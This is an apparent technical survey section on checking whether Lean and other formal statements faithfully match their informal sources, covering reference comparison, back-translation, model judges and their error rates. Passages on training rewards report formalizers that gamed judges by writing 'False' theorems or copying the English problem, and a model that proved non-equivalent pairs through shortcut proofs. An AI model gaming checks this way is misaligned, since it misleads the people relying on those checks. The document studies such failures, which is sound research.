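Four audits guard against proofs that bypass the assumed statement. In the first, before searching for a proof, the program tries to prove each part of the goal that the assumed statement does not contain, and rejects the pair if it succeeds. This catches a candidate that adds "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the reference. The second allows a proof to use only the assumed statement, logical rules, bridges and a few basic facts, such as that 0 is at most 1. The third rejects proofs that derive a contradiction from their assumptions and then conclude whatever they need, because such proofs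 would let vacuous statements through. In the fourth, the program repeats the successful steps without the assumed statement and rejects the proof if they still work.

Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on the 1,303 test pairs from ProofNetVerif that still compile in a current version of Lean. They also reviewed the pairs with a positive verdict and changed 102 verdicts to negative.

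| Verdicts used | Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Other pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Original | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

SemantEq-Eval does better under both sets of verdicts, but its lead in recall is small. Recall is higher in the lower half of the table because the review reduced the number of pairs counted as equivalent. The reviewers checked 88 of the 102 changed pairs because Li and colleagues' own programs had failed to accept them, so 65.6% may be somewhat too high. The perfect precision does not extend to all of ProofNetVerif. In another part, Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance, in which the candidate included an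 ordering that the reference lacks.

The audits make a clear difference on harder pairs. Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs, half from ProofNetVerif and half constructed to exploit known weaknesses. SemantEq-Eval accepted none of them as equivalent, but would have accepted 35 without its audits. BEq+ accepted 54. These figures don't measure how often such pairs occur in practice, particularly because the set includes all ten of BEq+'s errors under the revised verdicts.

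More computing power hardly helps the search. On a set of 407 equivalent pairs, Li and colleagues increased the processor time about ninefold, and the search confirmed three more as equivalent. Many of the remaining pairs need a proof that constructs a new mathematical object or establishes a new equation, and the search is designed to do neither.

### When a language model writes the proofs

A language model can do both, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol try to prove each direction for those 407 pairs and for 104 non-equivalent ones. Two of their four prompts required only a proof that compiles. The model proved both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs with one of these prompts and 45 with the other. All these proofs were valid, so a checker that tests only whether equivalence can be proved would have accepted the pairs.

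Some of the proofs were simple shortcuts. One reference concerns the center of a group, which is the set of elements that commute with all others. It states that the center of a product of two groups has the same structure as the product of their centers, while the candidate states that the two are equal as sets. To prove the candidate, the model gave the reference a name but never used it, and instead cited a Mathlib theorem identical to the candidate.

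In another, more inventive proof, the model derived the reference from a candidate that looks weaker. The reference states that in any partially ordered set, a lower bound of a nonempty subset is less than or equal to every upper bound of that subset. The candidate covers only linear orders, in which any two elements are comparable. The model proved the general theorem by applying the candidate to the logical values true and false, which are linearly ordered.

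Li and colleagues' second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, rejects both proofs. It reads the proof term and requires every part to depend on the assumed statement, applied to objects from the goal. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. With a prompt that told the model to derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement, it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for SemantEq-Eval. A stronger prover can therefore raise recall without loosening the standard for acceptance, although Li and colleagues tested only one model.

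People still have to decide what counts as a match with the reference. One competition problem is about functions on the positive real numbers. The reference builds positivity into the type of the functions, while the candidate uses all real numbers and makes positivity one of the conditions on a solution. A handwritten Lean proof shows that the two are logically equivalent, and a strong language model also classified them as equivalent. Li and colleagues still classified them as different, because the candidate includes the claim that every function in its solution set is positive, which the reference doesn't need. Other mathematicians might reasonably call this a difference in presentation.

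### When the reference is wrong, narrow or missing

If a reference formalization contains a mistake, a candidate that repeats the mistake passes, and a faithful candidate may fail. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the references, almost a third, in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, a widely used benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises. They released a corrected version and used it for their own experiments.

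A correct reference can also differ from the source. The exercise about upper and lower bounds comes from a textbook by Walter Rudin, in which all ordered sets are linearly ordered. The candidate is therefore a faithful translation of Rudin's text, although SemantEq-ProofAudit correctly found that it makes a different claim from the reference, which is more general.

A rejection is weak evidence that two statements differ, because it means only that the program found no acceptable proof. Under the revised verdicts, SemantEq-Eval rejected 127 of 369 equivalent pairs. A rejection also does not show how close the candidate came to the trusted formalization. *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a graded score based on the structure of the two statements. The score can help rank candidates, but it does not come with a proof that anyone can check.

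BEq+ also compares only theorems, although a theorem's meaning depends on its definitions. For projects that formalize whole theories, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a checker that also compares definitions and new types with the reference. It relies on definitional equality, so it accepts renamed variables but can reject a definition whose equivalence to the reference needs a proof.

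The most basic limit is that a new specification has no trusted formal version to compare it with. Someone who wants a formal safety rule for a new machine has only the English text and their own intention. If a trusted formal version existed, they could use it instead. A solver can compare two machine-made versions with each other, but neither is a trusted standard.

### Measuring other checks and training formalizers

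Comparison with a reference is still useful for measurement. Researchers can run a check that needs no reference, such as a model judge, on statements that have one and count how often the check disagrees with the comparison. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, uses an adapted version of BEq to find translations that compile but change the theorem. The adapted version replaces BEq's language model with fixed tactics so that others can reproduce the scores.

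BEq+ is also better at ranking formalizers than at judging single statements. Poiroux and colleagues compared its scores with human evaluations for 65 combinations of models and methods and found a correlation of 0.974 (1 is perfect). The correlation was 0.655 for the share of statements that compile. But BEq+ greatly underestimates how many statements are right. For GPT-4o with their best method, human evaluators judged 45.1% of the formalizations correct, while BEq+ accepted 23.4%.

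Developers can also use the comparison in training, either by keeping only the generated statements that match a reference or by rewarding a model for producing them. The model then learns to write any unfaithful statements the comparison accepts and to avoid any valid rewordings it rejects. *AIProver* uses the tactics of BEq+ for its reward but treats the two directions of implication separately. A candidate that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference gets half the reward, so that a near miss gets more than an unrelated statement. Another reason for changing how BEq+ is used was that it can accept incomplete candidates when the reference is easy to prove. If Lean's automation can prove the reference alone, the reference follows from any candidate, so the original BEq+ accepts a candidate that covers only a special case, and a model trained on that result would get full credit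 for leaving out most of the theorem.

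## Translating the formal statement back into ordinary language

When there is no trusted formalization, another way to check a formal statement is back-translation, which puts it back into ordinary language so that even someone who can't read Lean can compare it with the original text. This is also the easier direction of translation. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *claimcheck* that in 2022 researchers noticed a language model translating formal mathematics into English far more reliably than English into formal mathematics.

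There are two ways to use the returned text. In a text comparison, a person or a language model compares it with the original. For example, the system in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (2024) translates its formal description of what a program should do back into ordinary language for the developer to inspect. In a roundtrip check, a model formalizes the returned text again, and a solver compares the two formulas. The solver's answer is exact, but it applies only to the formulas, not to the original text.

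### One traffic rule through the roundtrip

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested a roundtrip check on Texas law in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules on matters such as hunting licenses and protected species, and ran the whole procedure with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

A solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same vocabulary, so the researchers first fixed a list of terms for each area of law. The traffic list includes the kind of a vehicle, the kind of a roadway, whether a vehicle is on a roadway at a given time, and its speed at that time. These terms are enough for a simple made-up rule: "A vehicle in an alley may not go faster than 15 miles per hour, unless it is an emergency vehicle." The check has four steps:

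1. **Formalize.** A model turns the rule into a formula: for every vehicle v, roadway r and time t, if v is on r at time t, r is an alley and v is not an emergency vehicle, then the speed of v at time t is at most 15.
2. **Back-translate.** In a separate call, the model receives the formula but not the rule. It returns: "At any time, a vehicle in an alley that is not an emergency vehicle must travel at 15 miles per hour or less."
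3. **Formalize again.** In a third call, the model receives only the returned text. Suppose it writes: if v is on r at time t, r is an alley and the speed of v is above 15, then v is an emergency vehicle.
4. **Compare.** The solver, Z3, searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. There is none, so the formulas are equivalent, although they look different.

Suppose the third step had produced "below 15" instead of "at most 15". Z3 would return the case of a car driving in an alley at exactly 15 miles per hour, which the first formula allows and the second forbids. One of the three translations must have changed the meaning, but Z3 cannot determine which.

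A language model then looks for the faulty translation. It compares the rule with the first formula, the first formula with the returned text, and the returned text with the second formula, stopping at the first mismatch. Here it should find the mismatch in the last pair and identify the third translation as faulty. Another call uses the model's explanation to correct only that translation. If an earlier translation is faulty, the system corrects it and redoes the ones after it. The solver then compares the formulas again, and the system allows up to three rounds of repair.

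### How repair affects agreement

Amrollahi and colleagues compared this targeted repair with starting over from the original rule, allowing up to three attempts with each method. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas ended up equivalent.

| Rules | Translation and repair | Diagnosis | No repair | Starting over | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
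| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1% | 85.5% | 94.7% |

Targeted repair did better than starting over only when Claude made the diagnosis. But when Claude was also the translator, repair's small lead on the wildlife rules disappeared after the researchers ran the experiment twice more.

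GPT-5.2 picked the first translation as the faulty one in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Repairing the first translation means redoing the other two, so this amounted to starting over with an extra step. With GPT-5.2's diagnoses, each repaired wildlife rule took about 26 model calls, compared with 12 for starting over and 6 with Claude's diagnoses. This was partly because the researchers had instructed the model to check the translations in order and stop at the first mismatch. When they asked GPT-5.2 to consider all three together, the share of first-round diagnoses that picked the first translation fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. They did not repeat the repairs with the new instructions, so it is unclear whether these diagnoses were more accurate.

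Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better formal rules. Only the first formula is meant for use. The two later translations serve to check it, and repairing either one leaves it unchanged. When the system used Claude on the traffic rules, 76% of the diagnoses pointed to one of those later translations.

A small human evaluation supports this reading. One of the researchers judged 25 formal rules from the Claude runs without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed the check, 13 were faithful and 1 had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor errors, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms about the formal rule. The researcher agreed with the system's diagnosis in 7 of the 11 failed cases.

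### When both formulas contain the same error

Suppose the first translation of the alley rule drops the exception: for every vehicle v, roadway r and time t, if v is on r at time t and r is an alley, then the speed of v is at most 15. An accurate back-translation is "No vehicle in an alley may ever go faster than 15 miles per hour." Formalizing that sentence accurately produces the same formula. The solver finds the two formulas equivalent and the rule passes, although it forbids an ambulance from driving through an alley at 20.

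If the second and third translations preserve meaning, the second formula will be equivalent to the first, even if the first translation is wrong. A roundtrip check can therefore flag an error in the first translation only if a later translation also changes the meaning. More accurate models make that less likely, so the check may become less sensitive to the errors that matter.

The diagnosis step would probably detect the missing exception, because it compares the original rule with the first formula. But that step runs only after the formulas disagree. Someone has to compare the returned text with the original to find that "unless it is an emergency vehicle" is missing.

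Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call agreement necessary but not sufficient for a faithful formalization. But the false alarms in their human evaluation suggest that a formalization can be faithful without agreement.

They also compared each original rule with the returned text, but only to analyze the results, not to guide repairs. A small language model judged whether the two texts implied each other, and the researchers counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the texts as unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, with each model making its own diagnoses, rules that failed the solver check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, depending on the model and the area of law. Over the four runs, 23 of 75 failing rules had drifted, compared with 57 of 378 passing rules. A failed check is therefore a useful warning, but most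 of the rules that drifted had passed.

Even this comparison may miss the error in the alley rule. Removing an exception makes a rule stricter, and the researchers put returned texts that seemed stricter than the original in a separate category, "strengthened". They did not count this category as drift because accurate but wordy back-translations of legal text often fell into it too.

Although accurate later translations hide errors in the first, the check still predicts drift, probably because some rules are hard to translate at every stage. In 26 cases, no repair method brought the formulas into agreement. The researchers found recurring causes: missing vocabulary, nested conditions, numerical limits that depend on something else, and exceptions. For some exceptions, the back-translation turned "this duty does not apply if" into a positive statement, and the next translation reversed the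 meaning.

### Keeping the back-translator away from the original

Comparing the original text with the back-translation works only if the back-translation describes the formal statement accurately. A model that has read the original is biased toward reading the formal statement as equivalent and may repeat the original instead. For example, if the formal statement omits the exception for emergency vehicles, the model could restore it, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

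Amster and colleagues measured this effect with their tool, claimcheck. One model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the original request, and another checks whether the description and the request express the same guarantee. One of their examples is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The request was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification required the result to contain everything except the last element. The first model described the specification correctly, even though the program was named `remove_front`, and the second model flagged that the specification removed the wrong element.

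The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a text and a formal statement, using the proof languages Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They made most of the unfaithful pairs by deliberately changing a correct one. About a third of all pairs contained a formal statement that had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so that a model could not succeed just by spotting edits. When the researchers gave the back-translator the original text, the share of unfaithful pairs the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the language.

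They also compared the tool with a single model call given the text, the formal statement, and the same list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. Each method's score was the average of the share of faithful pairs it accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs it rejected. The tool scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, and the single call between 83.0% and 88.9%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the Lean pairs, the tool accepted about 87% of the faithful statements, compared with 71% for the single call, but it rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 95.9%. A user who cares most about missed errors might therefore prefer the single call.

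The benefit also depends on which model makes the final decision. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest one tested, the two methods scored within a point of each other. The version of claimcheck in that test also showed Gemini the formal statement, which had lowered scores in the main experiment, so claimcheck might have scored slightly better without it.

The original text can also reach the back-translator by accident. *Herald* (2024), which describes a dataset and a model for translating mathematics into Lean, reports an extreme case in which the model wrote no formal statement for an exercise, only Lean comments that repeated the exercise and discussed a proof. The file compiled because Lean ignores comments, but the back-translator also received the comments, and its output passed the text comparison. Removing comments before back-translation would have prevented this. Amster and colleagues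 discarded results from an early version of their own experiment after finding that it had leaked labels to the models showing how each pair had been made.

A back-translator can restore an exception missing from the formula without seeing the original text, because it has learned what traffic laws usually contain. Comparing the two texts would then miss the error, but a roundtrip check could catch it, because the second formula would contain the exception and the first would not. The two checks partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Amrollahi and colleagues suggest adding a text check to their repair loop but have not tested this.

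### Familiar names and fluent sentences

In mathematics, a familiar name can hide an error. One exercise in *Herald* is to prove that the polynomial x² + y² − 1 cannot be factored. The model's formal statement used `X` and `Y` without defining them, so Lean treated them as any two polynomials. This made the statement false, because the expression is 0 when `X` is 1 and `Y` is 0. It still passed the text comparison, presumably because `X` and `Y` looked like the usual unknowns.

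Guessing the usual meaning can cause false alarms too. Another exercise states that if a product of topological spaces is regular, then each of the spaces is regular. The formal statement was correct, but the back-translator returned the converse, that a product of regular spaces is regular, which is also a standard theorem. The check therefore rejected the formal statement.

Even an accurate back-translation may be too vague to reveal an error. *Herald* includes the claim that 1729 is the smallest positive integer that is the sum of two different cubes in two ways. The formal version counts 1³ + 2³ and 2³ + 1³ as two ways, so 9 qualifies and the formal claim is false. The phrase "a sum of two cubes in two ways" describes both versions, and this statement also passed.

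Quantifiers are especially easy to blur in English. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points.) A faithful formalization states that there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. With the quantifiers swapped, it states that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y itself. But both translate naturally into English as "every value of f on K is at most its value at some point of K."

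Their example also contains a boundary case. The original text is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so a correct formalization must require the set to be nonempty. A perfect back-translation matches the original word for word if the formalizer forgets this condition, but includes the extra condition if the formalizer remembers it, so a strict comparison may reject the correct formalization. Back-translation can't help here because the original leaves the condition unstated by convention.

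More detailed comparisons can solve some of these problems. *claimcheck* describes Monty, a system from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) in which one model describes a formal assertion and another compares the description with the original clause by clause. This should make omitted conditions harder to miss. *FMC* (2025), which formalizes competition problems, tells the comparing model to check that both the conditions and the goal match, because a formal statement may contain every element of the problem but confuse what is given with what is to be proved.

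In an example from *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the task was to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term differs from the one before by the same amount. The formal version assumed this and then asked for a proof of it. A summary that mentioned the sequence, its equation and the arithmetic property, without saying which were assumed and which were to be proved, would still sound right.

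### How many mathematical errors it catches

Mohammad and Sheikh used fixed rules to introduce errors into 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, then tested whether back-translation could detect them. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 3% of faithful statements, it caught 58.9% of the errors, including 66% of the quantifier errors but only 40% of those involving the wrong type of object. A model that compared the English directly with the Lean code caught 63.3% overall. This was a workshop paper, and artificial errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

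Yu and colleagues tested back-translation and direct comparison on model-written formalizations that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. The problems came from China's university entrance exam. Back-translation had a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%, which appears to mean that 93% of the formalizations it accepted were correct, but it rejected half of the correct ones. Direct comparison accepted all the correct formalizations, but only 73% of those it accepted were correct. Both methods used DeepSeek-V3, which is now an old model.

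Acceptance was much less reliable in *Herald*. The model made 128 attempts at each of 185 undergraduate exercises, and an exercise counted as solved if any attempt compiled and passed the text comparison. By this measure, it solved 151. Experts examined the first accepted attempt at each of these and found that a third had errors, which were minor in 24 cases and major in 26.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, applied the same procedure to a benchmark of competition problems, using a newer model for the comparison. The automated check accepted at least one of Herald's 128 attempts for 97.5% of the test problems, while experts found 62.7% of the translations faithful. The experts looked only at the first attempt that compiled, so the gap does not directly measure the check's error rate. With one attempt per problem, the check accepted fewer translations than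 the experts did: 49.6% against 55.3% for Herald, and 58.6% against 88.1% for Kimina, another translation model.

Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts give the comparing model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 3% of unfaithful statements, and its mistakes are independent. If a model produces 128 unfaithful versions of a problem, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. Real mistakes are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a check that is adequate for one translation can be nearly useless for choosing one from many.

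## Asking a language model whether the statement matches

A model judge compares the original text with the formal statement to check whether they mean the same thing. This takes one model call and needs neither a trusted formalization nor a back-translation, so most recent work on autoformalization relies on it.

The simplest judges answer yes or no. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses a grade from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, the judge must ignore the proof, compare the quantifiers, assumptions and types of objects, and tolerate harmless differences in coding. It must also reject a statement that replaces a difficult concept with a placeholder, for example by defining it as "true". A grade of 9 allows only a tiny mismatch, while 4 to 6 means the statement compiles but makes a materially different claim.

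### Judging clause by clause

Instead of giving one overall verdict, a judge can go through the text clause by clause, as in Monty, the system for Java programs from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. In one example, a program inserts an element into a list, and the requirement is that if the position is valid, the new element ends up there. Monty works as follows:

1. A model writes five candidate formalizations. One of them applies only if the position is smaller than the length of the list.
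2. A model describes each candidate in English.
3. A judge checks that every clause of the requirement has a counterpart in the description, and the reverse. It gives a score from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match.
4. Monty averages eight such scores and drops candidates below 0.6. The candidate above gets 0.525, because positions count from 0 and it leaves out insertion at the very end of the list.

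Another candidate got a perfect score although it crashes when the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. Its English description is only that the two elements are equal, which sounds right. Monty found the crash by running the candidate on generated inputs.

The clause score alone is a weak signal. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, it ranked the correct one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a direct judgment and 50% for guessing. When the complete system, Monty, was tested on 416 assertions with Qwen2.5-Coder, 91.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 75% of the model's first attempts. The improvement came mainly from Monty giving no answer for 72 assertions, as the number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315.

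A prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) requires the judge to quote the source words that each formal statement expresses. The judge may answer "unknown" if it has a real quote but can't decide. A general rule fails if no source sentence states it, even if it is true, which keeps the judge from filling gaps with its own knowledge.

### Models trained to judge

Before general-purpose models were good at this task, researchers trained small models for it. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained one on matching pairs of English and Lean statements. It scores a pair by averaging two numbers. The first measures how probable the formal statement is under the model, given the English, and the second measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two statements are. A pair passes if the average is above 0.7.

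One example is a puzzle about invented units, which asks for a proof that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs, given that 7 ligs equal 4 lags and 9 lags equal 20 lugs. A faulty formal version concluded that 80 lugs equal the number 63 instead of 63 ligs. It compiled and looked almost identical to the correct version. The model gave the faulty version 0.94 for similarity but only 0.25 for probability, so it failed with an average of about 0.59.

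When FormalAlign judged statements resembling its training data, 94% of the formalizations it accepted were correct, compared with only 67% to 69% on competition problems. Lu and colleagues also tested how well it could distinguish the correct formalization from altered versions. In their results table, GPT-4 scored higher than FormalAlign on three of the four test sets, although they claim in the abstract that FormalAlign did better on one of those three.

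Newer trained judges, often called critics, write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *CriticLean* (2025) started with 4,000 formalizations, half of them correct, on which experts had commented. It used another model to expand the comments into detailed explanations, then trained the critic by rewarding verdicts that matched the expert labels. To make more training examples, it used a model to insert errors from an expert checklist into correct statements. In use, the formalizer receives the critic's objections and tries again. This process produced a collection of 285,957 statements. FormalRx, the system with 28 error categories, also locates and corrects errors.

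Specialized training did not make the critic more accurate than large general models. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 859 expert-labeled statements. A 14-billion-parameter CriticLean model was right 79.1% of the time, while the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. The critic's precision and recall imply that it accepted about a third of the unfaithful statements.

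### Two judges and 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison of model judges with people. They took 227 university-level statements from four textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, none of which had a formal version. They accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. Adding Gemini made little difference, because it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

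Three human reviewers then graded how Harmonic's system, Aristotle, had translated a random sample of the statements. The automatic verdict matched the reviewers' majority on 54 of the 59 translations (91.5%), though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. Six of the 59 did not compile, so they needed no judge. On the other 53, the model judges matched the majority 48 times. LeanScorer, the scoring method from Yu and colleagues' *Mathesis*, matched the majority on 45 of the 59.

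The judges' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections. The human majority agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances, but with only 4 of their 7 rejections of translations that compiled.

Zhang and colleagues also built an agent from GPT-5.2 that could request a draft translation, search Mathlib and run Lean. It produced translations that compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). The reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful, so more than a quarter of the compiling translations misstated the source. An expert checked 70 of the accepted translations and judged 67 of them faithful.

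One of the 54 was about the textbook statement that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption of the formal statement but lacks the identity. GPT-5.2 graded this translation 6 and Gemini graded it 10. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

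Many of the agent's errors appeared once it could run Lean. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With access only to Lean's error messages, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76, because an agent that rewrites a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. Across the versions of the agent that could run Lean, the judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Part of that drop must be because harder statements need more steps.

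### Why most rejections of the newest models were wrong

Zhang and colleagues then had two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, translate the same statements without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge. It accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own translations made without tools. It rejected 54 of the new models' translations that compiled, but only 4 of those contained real translation errors.

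That count comes from other models, not people. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, classified each rejection, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. They attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to flaws in the textbook statements and 7 to both. This review caught 47 of 57 errors in earlier translations that people had found unfaithful. If it missed errors at the same rate here, the true number of translation errors would be about 5 rather than 4. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, but three of the four errors it found were in its own translations, and the other was in GPT-6 Astra's.

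GPT-5.2 mostly objected to unusual but equivalent ways of writing a statement. It also graded inconsistently. One textbook statement says that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, a condition that separates points. This is a mistake in the book, since Y should be Hausdorff instead. GPT-5.2 gave a 4 to GPT-6 Astra's translation of the sentence as written, but a 10 to an essentially identical translation by Claude. The reviewing models found ten such pairs, and Lean proved the two translations equivalent in nine of them. In one pair, the translations were exactly the same but received grades of 10 and 2.

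The main change was that there were far fewer errors to find, though the judge also did a little worse. It wrongly rejected around 12% of the new models' acceptable translations, compared with an estimated 8% of the agent's. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of wrong statements and 10% of right ones. The table shows what happens when it checks 10,000 statements.

| | 40% of statements wrong | 1% of statements wrong |
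|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements rejected | 3,800 of 4,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Right statements rejected | 600 of 6,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 86% | 9% |
| Wrong statements among those accepted | 200 of 5,600 (3.6%) | 5 of 8,915 (0.06%) |

If a share e of the statements is wrong, and the judge rejects a share d of the wrong statements and a share f of the right ones, then the share of its rejections that are justified is ed / (ed + (1 − e)f). For this judge, this share is below half when fewer than about 9.5% of the statements are wrong.

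A system that automatically rewrites whatever the judge rejects would then mostly rewrite faithful statements. The judge's acceptances become more trustworthy if it still catches 95% of the errors, but it may not, because the few errors a strong formalizer makes may be subtler than the ones researchers used to measure the judge. Zhang and colleagues reviewed only the new models' rejected translations, so they don't know how many errors GPT-5.2 accepted.

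None of the fixes they tried helped much:

- **A second judge.** When they counted a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation, all 4 real errors remained, but so did 29 of 49 unjustified rejections.
- **Repeated grading.** GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, and 37 of the 50 unjustified rejections stood. Most of its mistakes were therefore not random.
- **Definitions.** They gave GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions and had it regrade translations that it or Gemini had rejected but people considered faithful. It accepted the same 8 of 16 with the definitions as without them.

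### When the verdict becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. As with rewards based on a reference formalization, a formalizer rewarded for a judge's approval learns to write whatever the judge accepts.

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a formalizer with a reward that required its output to compile and to satisfy a model judge. When they removed the judge, the formalizer learned to write a theorem that just states `False`, which always compiles. When they removed the compiler instead, it learned to copy the English problem into its answer. The judge approved 74.7% of these answers, although almost none compiled.

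With both checks in place, neither trick earned a reward. To look for less obvious ones, Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 outputs by hand. A judge accepted 50.4% and people accepted 38.8%. For a formalizer trained without this reward, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points higher than people's in both cases, so they found no evidence that training had exploited the judge. However, this judge was Qwen2.5-7B, while most of the training had used DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison can't rule out that the formalizer had learned to exploit errors specific to DeepSeek-V3. The output they print as an example is also unfaithful. The problem assumes that a function f has a constant imaginary part, but the formal version assumes only that f(z) and f(w) have the same imaginary part whenever f(z) = f(w), which is true of every function.

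Stronger judges are harder to fool. *RLSR* (2025) tested using language models as judges to set the reward on other reasoning tasks. The models being trained learned to fool small judges with misleading formatting and calculations, but GPT-4o resisted. Even a fairly accurate checker lets some errors into the reward. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses formal proofs to decide which answers to math problems to reward. A checker first compares each formalization with the problem and rejects those it judges not to match. On one benchmark, about one in eight of the formalizations it accepted did not match.

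Chen and colleagues also rewarded their formalizer, ReForm, for accurate self-criticism. ReForm writes a statement, criticizes it and revises it. It earned a reward when the final statement compiled and satisfied the CriticLean critic, and further rewards when a second model judged its criticisms accurate. Without the further rewards, the self-criticism could have become superficial. Removing them lowered the score on university competition problems from 57.3% to 52.1%.

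Since the critic accepts about a third of unfaithful statements, ReForm had plenty of opportunity to exploit it. Chen and colleagues had two other judgments of the 8-billion-parameter version's output:

| Benchmark | Critic used in training | Second model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition problems (miniF2F) | 92.2% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| Undergraduate exercises (ProofNet) | 69.4% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

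The critic overrated ReForm by about six points on the first benchmark and not at all on the second. It also scored a rival formalizer higher than the second model did, by 5.8 and 7.5 points on the two benchmarks, so its higher score for ReForm is not a clear sign that ReForm exploited it. The second model isn't fully independent, because it had graded ReForm's criticisms. The human figures are therefore the best evidence that ReForm learned to write faithful statements and not just statements that the critic scores highly.

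Other developers block particular shortcuts. A program specification that allows every result is easy to verify, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward to specifications that allow every result.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write program specifications in Lean that can be run on test cases. It bases much of the reward on evidence that does not depend on a model's opinion. A specification gets the full reward only if it passes the tests and model judges approve it. A test counts only if it uses the definitions the model has written, and hard-coded answers get no reward. On a separate benchmark scored against expert-written specifications, this training raised the larger model's success rate from 57.3% to 91.9%. Experts confirmed 90 of 100 outputs that had passed all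 the checks, and the errors in the other ten were all in the part that defines which inputs are valid.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that misreads the text in the same way as the formalizer will accept the mistranslation. Zhang and colleagues discovered one such case only through a later check in Lean. The formalizer had translated a theorem about series using `HasSum`, Mathlib's notion of a sum, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence, although the textbook does not. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers had accepted the translation.

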